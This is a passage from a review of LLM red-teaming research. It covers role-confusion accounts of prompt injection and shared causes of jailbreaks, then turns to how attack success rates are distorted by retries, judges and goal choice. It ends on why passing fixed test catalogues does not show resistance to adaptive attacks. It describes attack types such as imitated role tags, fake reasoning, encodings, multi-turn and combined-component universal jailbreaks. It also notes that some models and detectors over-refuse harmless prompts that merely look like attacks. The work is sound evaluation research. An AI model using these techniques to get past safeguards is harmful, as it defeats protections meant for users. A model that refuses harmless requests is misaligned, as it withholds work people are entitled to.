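| Attention drawn to the untrusted text | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe trained to recognise injections | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role signal was better at picking out attacks that worked, which fits the role-confusion account, but the attention signal was better still. The probe trained to recognise injections did the opposite. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model may easily recognise and reject an obvious injection. If so, obvious injections may be less dangerous than less obvious ones.

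These are also correlations, and the choice of attacks may have influenced them. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, all made with one recipe. These replacements make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a signal could score well there partly because it responds to what the recipe added. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, yet the role signal differs more between successful and failed attacks, so the recipe probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

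### Do different jailbreaks share a cause?

Two 2024 studies of jailbreaks seem to disagree. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) examined 25 types of jailbreak in four open-weight models. For each type that worked well, they calculated the average difference between the model's activity on harmful requests with the jailbreak and on the same requests without it.

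These differences clustered by type. In two of the models, the clusters also formed groups much as a person reading the prompts would group them, with fictional framings near each other and evil characters near each other. This seems to support sorting attacks by appearance.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted the difference for one type from the model's activity while it processed other types, using only attacks that had previously succeeded. After the subtraction, the average success rate was 14% or less for every type and model, and often zero. Subtracting random numbers of the same overall size left it at 57–71%. The method worked between types with nothing obvious in common, including role-play and machine-generated nonsense strings, and across the two causes that Wei and colleagues had proposed. Ball and colleagues concluded that the jailbreaks share a component.

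They didn't establish what the component is. One possibility was that jailbreaks make the model represent a request as less harmful. Most of the effective types did this, but the types that did it most strongly weren't the most successful. One role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to a Qwen model but lowered the harmfulness signal comparatively little.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that different attack methods exploit different features of the prompt. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five open-weight models to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time when their training had included the same methods, and over 80% in three of the models. When they left a method out of the training, accuracy on that method was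 usually much lower and often worse than guessing. The main exception was a Mistral model with little safety training.

It would be misleading to treat these as a straight contradiction, because the studies tested different things.

 

Ball and colleagues changed the model's activity and checked whether it refused, while Kirch and colleagues tried to predict from the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed. Subtracting a jailbreak's effect may push a model towards refusal whatever had prevented it, so two attacks that can be stopped this way may still work differently inside the model.

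The probes may also have done poorly on unfamiliar methods because they had learned to identify the familiar ones. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could do well on familiar methods just by identifying which one was used, but that wouldn't help with a new one. Kirch and colleagues accept that the methods may share features that their probes couldn't find.

A shared last step is useful to a developer because one defence might stop many kinds of attack. It is less useful to a tester predicting which variant of an attack will get through, since that depends on how each attack reaches the last step. Both studies used small models that are now old, so neither settles how many separate causes a current model has.

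### Choosing the right feature of style

The role experiments suggest that surface style and mechanism are hard to separate. Style is visible in the prompt, but it is also part of the mechanism if the model uses it to identify the speaker. A catalogue's editors can therefore go wrong if they group attacks by a feature that the model doesn't use, or by one that covers several different effects.

The category "formatting" has both problems. "Imitates a trusted role" comes closer to naming a mechanism. It can cover both an imitated user tag and a plain sentence claiming to come from the user, because either can make a command register as user text. It excludes the rewritten reasoning, which makes the same argument in the same place but mostly fails. It also separates a label that names the user from a similar label that names a tool.

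The role a text imitates may therefore predict an attack's success better than the markup it uses. Ye and colleagues' results suggest this, but their statistical model included the claimed role and not the type of markup, so it doesn't compare the two. A direct test would try the same command in every combination of several roles and formats, and measure whether role or format affected success more.

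The probes could also give developers a more useful description of Promptfoo's authoritative markup than its present label. If a request formatted as a compliance document registers as system text, the strategy belongs with imitated role tags. If it registers as user text and the model still complies, deference to authority or the excuse in the document would be a better explanation.

### Does the cause carry over to other models?

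There is some evidence that a cause found in one model also applies to others, as it would need to for a catalogue that covers dozens. The attack that imitates reasoning also succeeded, without modification, on 74–92% of requests to models from three other developers.

Other findings support the objection. In gpt-oss-20b, adding or removing a space before one common word can change how strongly it registers as reasoning, a side effect of that model's message format. Yu and colleagues had to calculate their directions separately for each model, and even within one model a direction often failed when the attack came from a different source. One direction cut the success rate of attacks through tool output from 85% to 15% but had little effect on attacks through workplace chat or the agent's stored memory.

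*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a June write-up of the same research, reports that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. The researchers think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, but still don't identify roles correctly. They also note that the reasoning role is harder to separate from the others in many models than in gpt-oss-20b.

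Many models may give extra weight to text that resembles a trusted role, though the features that create the resemblance vary with each model's training. A catalogue that records suspected causes could therefore list the role an attack imitates, along with the models tested and the test dates.

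## What does an attack success rate for each category show?

An attack success rate for a category shows how often one set of prompts worked on one target, with a given number of attempts and a given judge. Changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points, so it isn't a fixed property of the category.

### What the rate counts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break the measure into parts. A tester starts with *n* goals, each a plain harmful request, such as asking the furniture shop's chatbot for a refund it may not give. A transformation *T* turns each goal *P* into an attack, for example by encoding it. The target *L* answers *K* times, and a judge *J* scores each answer 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is then

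ASR = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxₖ *J*(*L*ₖ(*T*(*P*ᵢ)), *P*ᵢ)

where *L*ₖ is the target's *k*th answer. The maximum is 1 if any of the *K* answers succeeds, so the formula gives the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once. This equals the share of successful attempts only when *K* is 1, although people use the same name for both.

The tester usually wants to know how often such attacks would succeed across all the goals an attacker might have, as judged by someone who always applies the policy correctly. The measured rate estimates this using a sample of goals and an imperfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things and both do so accurately.

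### How each choice changes the number

Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method worked on 89% of goals, compared with 31% for an older method. But they gave their method 392 attempts at each goal and the older method only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, success on a single attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, so much of the reported advantage probably came from the repeated attempts. They also sent a Llama 2 model each plain request 50 times, without a jailbreak, and succeeded on 83% of the goals. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

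The goals matter just as much. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities and found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were fine. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Promptfoo's 2025 post *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends first sending the goals without any attack. If many already "succeed", the tester should suspect the goals or the judge.

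A judge can make two kinds of error, and their effect on the rate is easy to calculate:

observed rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly accepts × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two example systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. On the first, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures, so the observed rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly accepts 30%, so the observed rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet the second looks much less safe. They also cite a real case in which one judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

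False alarms matter most in categories where attacks rarely work. If the true success rate is 2% and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the observed rate is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are actually failures.

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the score at which an attack counts as successful. In Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for AI agents, the default threshold is 0.3 out of 1, which includes attacks that the agent only partly goes along with. Raising it to 0.7 leaves only substantial failures by the agent. The toolkit also leaves attacks that end in an error out of the rate, so if 10 of 100 attacks succeed and 50 crash, the reported rate is 20%, not 10%.

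Even a single setting on the target model can change the attack success rate a lot. When Cisco turned on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and changed nothing else, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell by about 45 percentage points.

### What stands behind Promptfoo's ranges?

Promptfoo's table of strategies gives an expected "ASR Increase" for 28 of its 32 strategies, including 40–60% for authoritative markup. It doesn't give the target, date, baseline or judge for any of these figures.

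It is unclear whether the percentages are increases in percentage points or increases relative to the original success rate. If plain requests succeed 10% of the time, an increase of 40–60 percentage points would give 50–70%, while a relative increase of 40–60% would give only 14–16%. Percentage points seem more likely, but then the ranges can't hold for every target. Three of the four multi-turn strategies have a range of 70–90%, and a gain of even 70 points is impossible if plain requests already succeed more than 30% of the time.

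Eleven of the 14 static strategies, from Morse code to text in images, have the same range of 20–30%. Separate measurements would probably have varied more. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, for example, Base64 worked far better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The code-sharing site DagsHub has an older copy of what seems to be the table's source file, which stores the ranges as fixed text. This copy predates the entry for authoritative markup, and its ranges match the current ones for every strategy in both versions. Nobody seems to have revised these estimates as models changed, though Promptfoo may have measurements that it hasn't published.

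One range per strategy would be a poor summary even if it were measured carefully. Cisco tested 15 closed models with several families of multi-turn strategy. Within each family, the success rates on the most and least resistant models were about 80–89 percentage points apart. Strands Agents treats success as depending on the combination of strategy, goal and target, and advises running several strategies instead of looking for the best one.

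Promptfoo's own post lists nine questions to ask about a published rate, and advises readers to treat the rate as "directional, not comparable" if they can't answer them. The table leaves nearly all of them unanswered. A new user can reasonably use it to decide which strategies to try first, but shouldn't expect the same gains on a particular chatbot.

### Small samples, retries and averages

If none of 50 attacks in a category succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 6%. At that rate, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so 6% is roughly the lowest rate that the tester can rule out with 95% confidence. The furniture shop ran only five tests for each combination of plugin and strategy, and a result of 0 of 5 is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. These calculations assume that the trials are independent, so 50 rewordings of one request are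 weaker evidence than 50 different requests.

A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But repeated attempts don't always help the attacker this much. If attacks always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never on the others, the average success rate is also 1%, but 100 attempts at every goal will still achieve only 1% of the goals.

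Now suppose that a category has 100 prompts, of which 90 never work and ten work 60% of the time. Its average is 6%, the same as in a category where every prompt works 6% of the time. The two categories look identical until the attacker retries:

| Attempts per prompt | Share that succeed at least once if all work 6% of the time | Share that succeed at least once if ten work 60% of the time and 90 never do |
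|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 27% | 10% |
| 20 | 71% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 10% |

The second category looks safer in the table, but an attacker who learns which ten prompts work can use only those and succeed 60% of the time on the first attempt. The developer needs to know which ten prompts these are much more than the average success rate. A tester who picks five of the 100 prompts at random has a 58% chance of missing all ten.

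Chouldechova and colleagues found that making a model's answers more random barely changed the average success rate on a single attempt, but gave more prompts at least a small chance of working, so retries helped the attacker more. To detect such differences, a tester has to run each attack several times and keep each attack's results separate. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) do this by repeating each attack with different random seeds, which vary the target's answers.

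### When other measures change the ranking

Xu and colleagues, whose seven attack categories an earlier section discussed, also ran a benchmark called Security Cube. It covers 13 attacks, five defences and four judges, though an appendix describes seven. They used 200 harmful goals and ten models, capped conversations at 20 turns and had people settle disagreements between two automated judges.

For each attack, they also measured how well prompts written against one model worked on another, how many tokens the attack used, and how much its results varied across ten prompts for the same question. The table lists the six attacks that best show how an attack can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

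| Attack and its category | Average success | Success after transfer | Average tokens used | Variation (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (strategy) | 67% | 32% | 5,682 | 0.44 |
| ActorBreaker (multi-round) | 61% | 31% | 81,789 | 0.15 |
| LLM-Adaptive (logprob) | 58% | 43% | 444,005 | 0.03 |
| CodeAttacker (strategy) | 55% | 18% | 889 | 0.06 |
| GPTFuzzer (template) | 52% | 8% | 15,959 | 0.24 |
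| PAP (strategy) | 49% | 36% | 13,790 | 0.20 |

ReNeLLM has the highest success rate of the 13 attacks but the most variable results. LLM-Adaptive ranks third on success and first on both transfer between models and consistency, but it uses about 500 times as many tokens as CodeAttacker. PAP ranks seventh on success and second on transfer. A company worried about amateurs with small budgets should therefore rank these attacks differently from one worried about prompts that work on several models.

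The extra measures also have weaknesses. Variation is zero whether all ten prompts for a question succeed or all ten fail, so an attack that always fails could get a perfect score for consistency.

The averages also combine very different targets. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on at least 91% of goals with six of the models and on at most 5% with the other four, so its 58% average isn't close to its result on any of them. An average for a whole category would be even less informative, because success rates for the four strategy-based attacks in the benchmark range from 26% to 67%, and the logprob category contains only LLM-Adaptive.

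The choice of goals could change a result completely. LLM-Adaptive never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max on the original 200 goals, but it succeeded on 74% of a new set that Xu and colleagues designed to overlap with the original as little as possible. They don't discuss this gap, and something else may have changed between the runs. Still, the first result alone would have made the model look immune to LLM-Adaptive.

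How well a defence works also depends on the target model. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt cut PAP's success by 94% on a Llama model and by 1% on a Mistral model.

Xu and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 300 test items. The best judge, which combines several models, gave an overall success rate within 0.3 percentage points of the human one. The rate from a simple yes-or-no judge was off by 11.7 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an overall rate, so a judge that matches people overall may still be unreliable for a particular category.

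### Does an incorrect answer count as a success?

Many judges count an answer as a success if it looks like what the attacker asked for, even if it wouldn't work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAV, a judge built to catch such answers. It splits an answer into steps, checks each step with a web search, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and scores how far someone could get by following them.

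SEAV rechecked samples of multi-step answers that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 answers from one benchmark (51%), 17 of 49 from the second (35%), 15 of 68 from the third (22%) and none of the 77 from the fourth. Because the share rejected varies so much, readers can't correct older success rates by reducing them all by the same amount.

SEAV also makes many mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 answers from models that gave a deliberately wrong answer instead of refusing. SEAV accepted 42% of these, while five other judging methods accepted 57–96%. Nobody checked that every answer was wrong, so some acceptances may have been correct. With a different model as the judge, SEAV accepted only 18%, which suggests that the choice of model matters about as much as the method. SEAV can also accept instructions that are too vague to follow.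 It costs about $200 per thousand answers, so a team that runs thousands of tests a day would probably use it only on a sample.

Whether a judge should consider correctness depends on the category. An insult can't be factually wrong in any useful sense, and the furniture shop's chatbot fails when it promises an unauthorised refund, even if it cites a policy that doesn't exist. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as those about making biological weapons, any answer other than a refusal is a failure. A judge that applies one rule to every category will therefore overcount some failures or undercount others.

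### Can a tester compare two categories?

A tester can compare two techniques fairly by applying both to the same goals with the same number of attempts. The judge may still misjudge one technique's results more often than the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks that contain nonsense strings may produce muddled answers, which some judges mistake for harmful ones.

Comparing success rates for two kinds of harm is harder because the goals differ. If attacks succeed on 30% of requests for hate speech and 10% of requests for help with crime, the model may be weaker on hate speech, or the hate speech requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test designers have no principled way to make requests equally difficult across categories, and often don't try.

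Cisco found that hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates in its single-message tests. Each model received the same number of prompts from a fixed set, so it is reasonable to compare models within a category. The ranking of the categories may partly reflect how Cisco's testers wrote the prompts.

The comparison makes more sense if the goals are a sample of what users ask. The rates then show which kind of harmful request gets through more often in practice, and this can help a company decide what to work on first.

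### When is a simple rate enough?

A simple rate can be very useful to a team that keeps its set-up fixed. If the goals, attacks, number of attempts and judge stay the same between two runs, many of the biases above will affect both runs similarly, so a large change in the rate probably reflects a change in the target. For this reason, the drop in Cisco's test of Grok is informative even if the absolute rates are unreliable.

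Small changes need more caution. In three rows of the furniture shop's grid, 13 of 75 attacks succeeded. If only nine succeed next month, the drop may just be chance.

A fixed test also becomes less reliable if the developer trains the target on it. Xu and colleagues trained two older models on the goals from their benchmark, and the average success rate fell by 27.9 percentage points. It fell by 26.1 points on new goals, so in this case the models had learned more than how to refuse the test questions. But both tests used the same 13 attacks, so they don't show whether the training helped against other attacks. The success rate can also become less accurate if a new version of the target answers in a style that the judge misreads more often.

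Anyone who wants to compare a category's rate with another team's needs to know more than the percentage. A comparable result should state:

- how many goals there were, who chose them, and how many succeeded without an attack
- how the tester transformed them, and whether the tester tuned the attack on the same goals or the same model
- the target's version, settings, system prompt and filters, and the date of the test
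- how many attempts each goal got, and whether testing stopped at the first success
- which judge and threshold the tester used, how often the judge errs on this category and target, and what happened to attacks that ended in an error
- the number of successes, a confidence interval, and how the successes were spread across the goals

Cisco does some of this by publishing margins of error and labelling results based on few tests. The furniture shop would have to label every cell of its grid. Its Crescendo attacks got an unauthorised promise in 4 of 5 tests, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 28% to over 99%. Plain requests succeeded in 2 of 5, and with so few tests the shop can't tell whether Crescendo made any difference.

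## Does passing every catalogued test show that a model resists new attacks?

No, a clean run shows only that the model resisted those tests. Whether it would resist new attacks depends on why it passed. Strands Agents advises users of its toolkit to treat a pass as evidence, not a guarantee, and warns that a pass in one risk category is not evidence about the others.

If a model resists every attack on a list and a tester concludes that it resists attacks in general, the tester is assuming that the list is a fair sample of what attackers will try and that whatever stopped the listed attacks will also stop others.

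A poor sample of attacks can be enough to test a good defence. If a company's software checks the user's permissions before any tool runs, the attacker's wording hardly matters, and a handful of tests may show that the check works. A defence that only recognises familiar prompts has to be tested against nearly everything an attacker might send.

### Do catalogues sample what attackers will try?

A catalogue is a sample of attacks that people chose to publish. Attackers can also read it, guess which entries developers have dealt with, and try something else. Testers can't easily compare the catalogue with real attacks, because incident collections such as OWASP's include only what people noticed and reported.

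Attackers can also change their approach when an attack fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that testers who adapted their attacks could defeat 12 defences, most of which had near-perfect scores in their original evaluations.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that face prompt injection, illustrates how much a fixed test can miss. The PIGuard filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, whichever model it protected. When the attacks adapted, 28.0% succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% against Gemini-2.5-Flash, with the same filter in place.

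*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap across several defences. With a small Qwen model as the target, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. To save money, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary cases.

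In a few of the *AutoDojo* comparisons, mostly against weak defences, fixed attacks succeeded more often than adaptive ones, so a team that stopped using fixed attacks would miss some vulnerabilities. The fixed set was least informative for Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 0.3% of the fixed attacks worked on that model with no added defence, so even a filter that did nothing would have scored almost perfectly.

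### Has the defence fixed anything?

A defence can stop an attack by recognising it or by removing the weakness it exploits. Testing against a list of attacks gives the same result either way.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a small classifier to tell prompt injections from harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, the classifier got every one right. Akhi then kept three types of attack out of the training data: disguised text (mostly encodings), instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test where calling everything an attack would have scored 66.0%. The classifier caught 88% of the attacks that used split instructions, but only 18% of those that used disguised text.

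Adding 24 examples of split and disguised attacks to the training data apparently taught the classifier to treat encoded text as an attack. On new prompts with structures that appeared nowhere in the training data, its detection of disguised attacks rose from 23% to 96%. But it also flagged 91% of the harmless instructions that Akhi had put in the same disguises, up from 8%.

A test made up only of attacks, like the one Giarrusso and colleagues used, would have shown the improvement but not the problem. Even unfamiliar attacks wouldn't have revealed it, because the classifier still caught every attack when Akhi changed both the encoding and the words that introduced it. The classifier had generalised well, but from the wrong feature. Akhi blames the training data, which had no harmless prompts in these forms, and plans to add some.

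The problem also affects a published detector from the company ProtectAI. That detector did much better than Akhi's own classifier on the withheld attacks, with 93.6% accuracy overall, but it flagged 88% of the harmless encoded prompts.

Chat models may do something similar. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with 11 known kinds of jailbreak. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% on plain requests to 18.7% under attack, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for. Or they may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the automated judge may have made mistakes. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. Maple and colleagues recommend looking at capability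 scores too, because a system that does nothing would be perfectly safe.

Recognizing known attacks is still useful. A furniture shop whose customers never write in Base64 loses little by blocking it, but the blocked attacks aren't evidence of how well the shop's model resists other attacks. Similarly, the leading models that resisted imitated reasoning in the tests by Ye and colleagues may still be fooled by a better imitation.

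Testers can check whether a model is reacting to an attack's form by sending harmless requests in the same form, as Zhang and colleagues did with look-alike characters. A model that refuses a request for a cake recipe written in the layout of a known jailbreak is probably reacting to the layout.

### What happens once the tests are public?

Publishing a set of attacks lets developers reproduce failures and train their models to avoid them. This protects users from anyone who copies an attack from the internet, but it also makes the set less useful as a test. Promptfoo itself says that static strategies are often already patched in the underlying models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) mostly adapted published attacks for the test they built for FAR.AI. They expected exact copies to work less well because developers patch widely circulated prompts.

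A developer may also train on a test without meaning to. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that test data can leak into safety training data. The model's score then rises, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to other prompts.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models that screen requests for harmful content, using both prompts from public collections and new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. Young suspects that some of the models had been trained on the public prompts.

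However, many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or ordinary corporate work, so they may have been harder than the public ones. A fairer comparison would use new prompts written in the same styles as the public ones. The size of the drop also varied a lot between models, and one lost only 6.5 percentage points.

Public test sets can be unrealistic as well as familiar. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that widely used safety datasets rely heavily on alarming words that models have learned to refuse, which makes the models look safer than they are.

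MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private, partly so that developers can't fit their models to them, but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers inspect the evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that private tests are harder for outsiders to check. Secrecy also gives only partial protection, because the benchmark uses known types of jailbreak from published research and practitioners' reports, and a developer can train on those types without seeing the prompts.

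### Are new attacks made of old parts?

Attackers may be less inventive than this suggests. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. The study extracted these skills from 32 attack papers published over two years and condensed them into a dictionary of basic components. Combinations of a few components could describe unseen attacks, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

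They also trained models on varied combinations of the components. These models resisted unseen attacks better, including attacks over several messages, and still refused few harmless requests. This result is more persuasive than the descriptions because the training could have failed to help. A large enough dictionary can describe almost any attack afterwards, just as an English dictionary already contains most of the words in next year's novels.

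*AttentionSwitch* (2026) also found that a defence can work against attacks it wasn't trained on. The defence adjusts selected parts of a model's attention mechanism, and one version was trained only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, almost the same as a version trained on plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak (96.6%). It also let through 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests, though it refused about 10% of the prompts in a test for excessive refusal. The researchers already knew the attacks they tested, so this is an easier test than facing someone who is trying to beat this particular defence.

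The study of reasoning-enabled task alignment was less encouraging about prompt injection. It found that defences trained on attacks remained brittle if the examples covered too few strategies. A jailbreak usually contains a harmful request, so a defence against jailbreaks may generalise by recognising harmful content. But an injected instruction, such as one to forward an email, can be ordinary except for who wrote it, so a defence against injection may have to track who has the authority to give instructions.

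### A catalogue of components

If most new attacks recombine known components, a catalogue should list those components so that testers can combine them. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) proposes seven components for prompt injection, including the innocent-looking document that carries the instruction, the method of hiding the instruction, and the route that returns results to the attacker. Red teamers could then vary one component at a time. McHugh gives worked examples but doesn't test whether teams that use the scheme find more failures.

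Timm and colleagues tested models with a catalogue of 67 components, such as personas, encodings, appeals to false authority and follow-up messages. Even with restrictions on which components can go together, these make more than 100 million combinations. In July 2026 the team tried 1,000 random combinations on the leading models of four companies, using requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

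Testing found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A list of 67 complete attacks could have missed many of these jailbreaks, because an attack component that does little alone may work well when combined with another.

Combining components at random also shows which ones matter. Each component appears alongside many others, so the team could compare the success rates of attacks with and without it. Some components raised the rate across models and topics, others helped only in certain cases, and a few had no effect or lowered it. An editor could use these results to decide which entries to keep, which is better than judging by how new a technique sounds.

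A catalogue of components can still be incomplete. The FAR.AI test leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the most robust models. It also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Even if a thousand randomly chosen combinations all fail, about 0.3% of the total could still work, which is 300,000 out of 100 million.

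Some testing tools now depend less on a list. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) showed that automated red teaming can work without a list of strategies written by people. One of Promptfoo's strategies builds its own taxonomy of attacks as it learns what works on a particular target. A team could compare the attacks these tools find with its catalogue and add any that are missing.

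### What helps testers find more?

FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard. A model that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails is open to attacks that other companies already know how to stop. This is a sensible use of a fixed list, because a failure is informative even if the list is a poor sample of possible attacks. However, developers could fix only the weaknesses that the standard covers. For example, between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks an expert found for biological requests fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose, so a standard that covered only biology would have missed the lack of improvement elsewhere.

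Testing a defence on held-out categories gives a better idea of how it will handle new attacks, as Akhi's drop from 100% to 75.5% shows. But the held-out material has to differ from the training material in content as well as name. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to train classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the score fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

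The classifiers had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless text, so a classifier could, for instance, safely label a prompt harmless because it looked like an email from one particular collection. Holding "role-play" prompts out of training while keeping other prompts from the same collection could leave that shortcut in place. Several standard techniques for making classifiers generalise failed to close the gap.

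Only the people who train a model or detector can hold a category out of its training. A company that rents a closed model can come closest by writing new attacks after the model's release, keeping them private, and writing harmless versions for comparison.

Human testers also find more, though how much more depends on how freely they can work. In the FAR.AI test, an experienced red-teamer built 500 combinations from the same 67 components. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, far more than the random search had found with twice as many attempts. But the expert had found better ways to attack the same weak points, since the expert's attacks worked best on the same models and topics as the random ones (the correlation was 0.93).

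That isn't surprising, since the expert could only use the listed components. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people could try whatever they liked, and they succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The competition had more than 500 participants, which few companies could arrange for every new version of a chatbot. A smaller team could run the listed attacks automatically and spend its time on attacks the list doesn't cover.

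Old entries also need review, because high scores leave little room to distinguish one model from the next. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report in *SSP-Bench* that average scores on common safety tests have reached 97.5% in one collection and at least 99% in another. They generated new prompts from documented incidents and dropped those that were too easy. On the fixed tests, models from Google's Gemma 3 family differed by only 1.1 percentage points. On the new prompts, they differed by 8.3 points, with the smallest model giving safe answers 93.8% of the time and the largest 85.5%.

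A fixed list of tests can still give a rough idea of which models are safer, even when it badly understates the differences between them. The ranking of 24 models on seven of the nine fixed tests agreed fairly well with their ranking on the new prompts (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). With all nine tests included, the two rankings seemed unrelated, largely because the other two tests measured whether a model's output contained harmful language, not whether the model refused harmful requests.

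*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. To keep results comparable over time, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends combining a stable set of items with hidden ones that change, and dating each release.

If every model passes an entry, evaluators can drop it from the benchmark and still use it for regression testing. Old attacks may predict new ones poorly, but they take little effort to run, and the next round of training could make a model vulnerable to them again.
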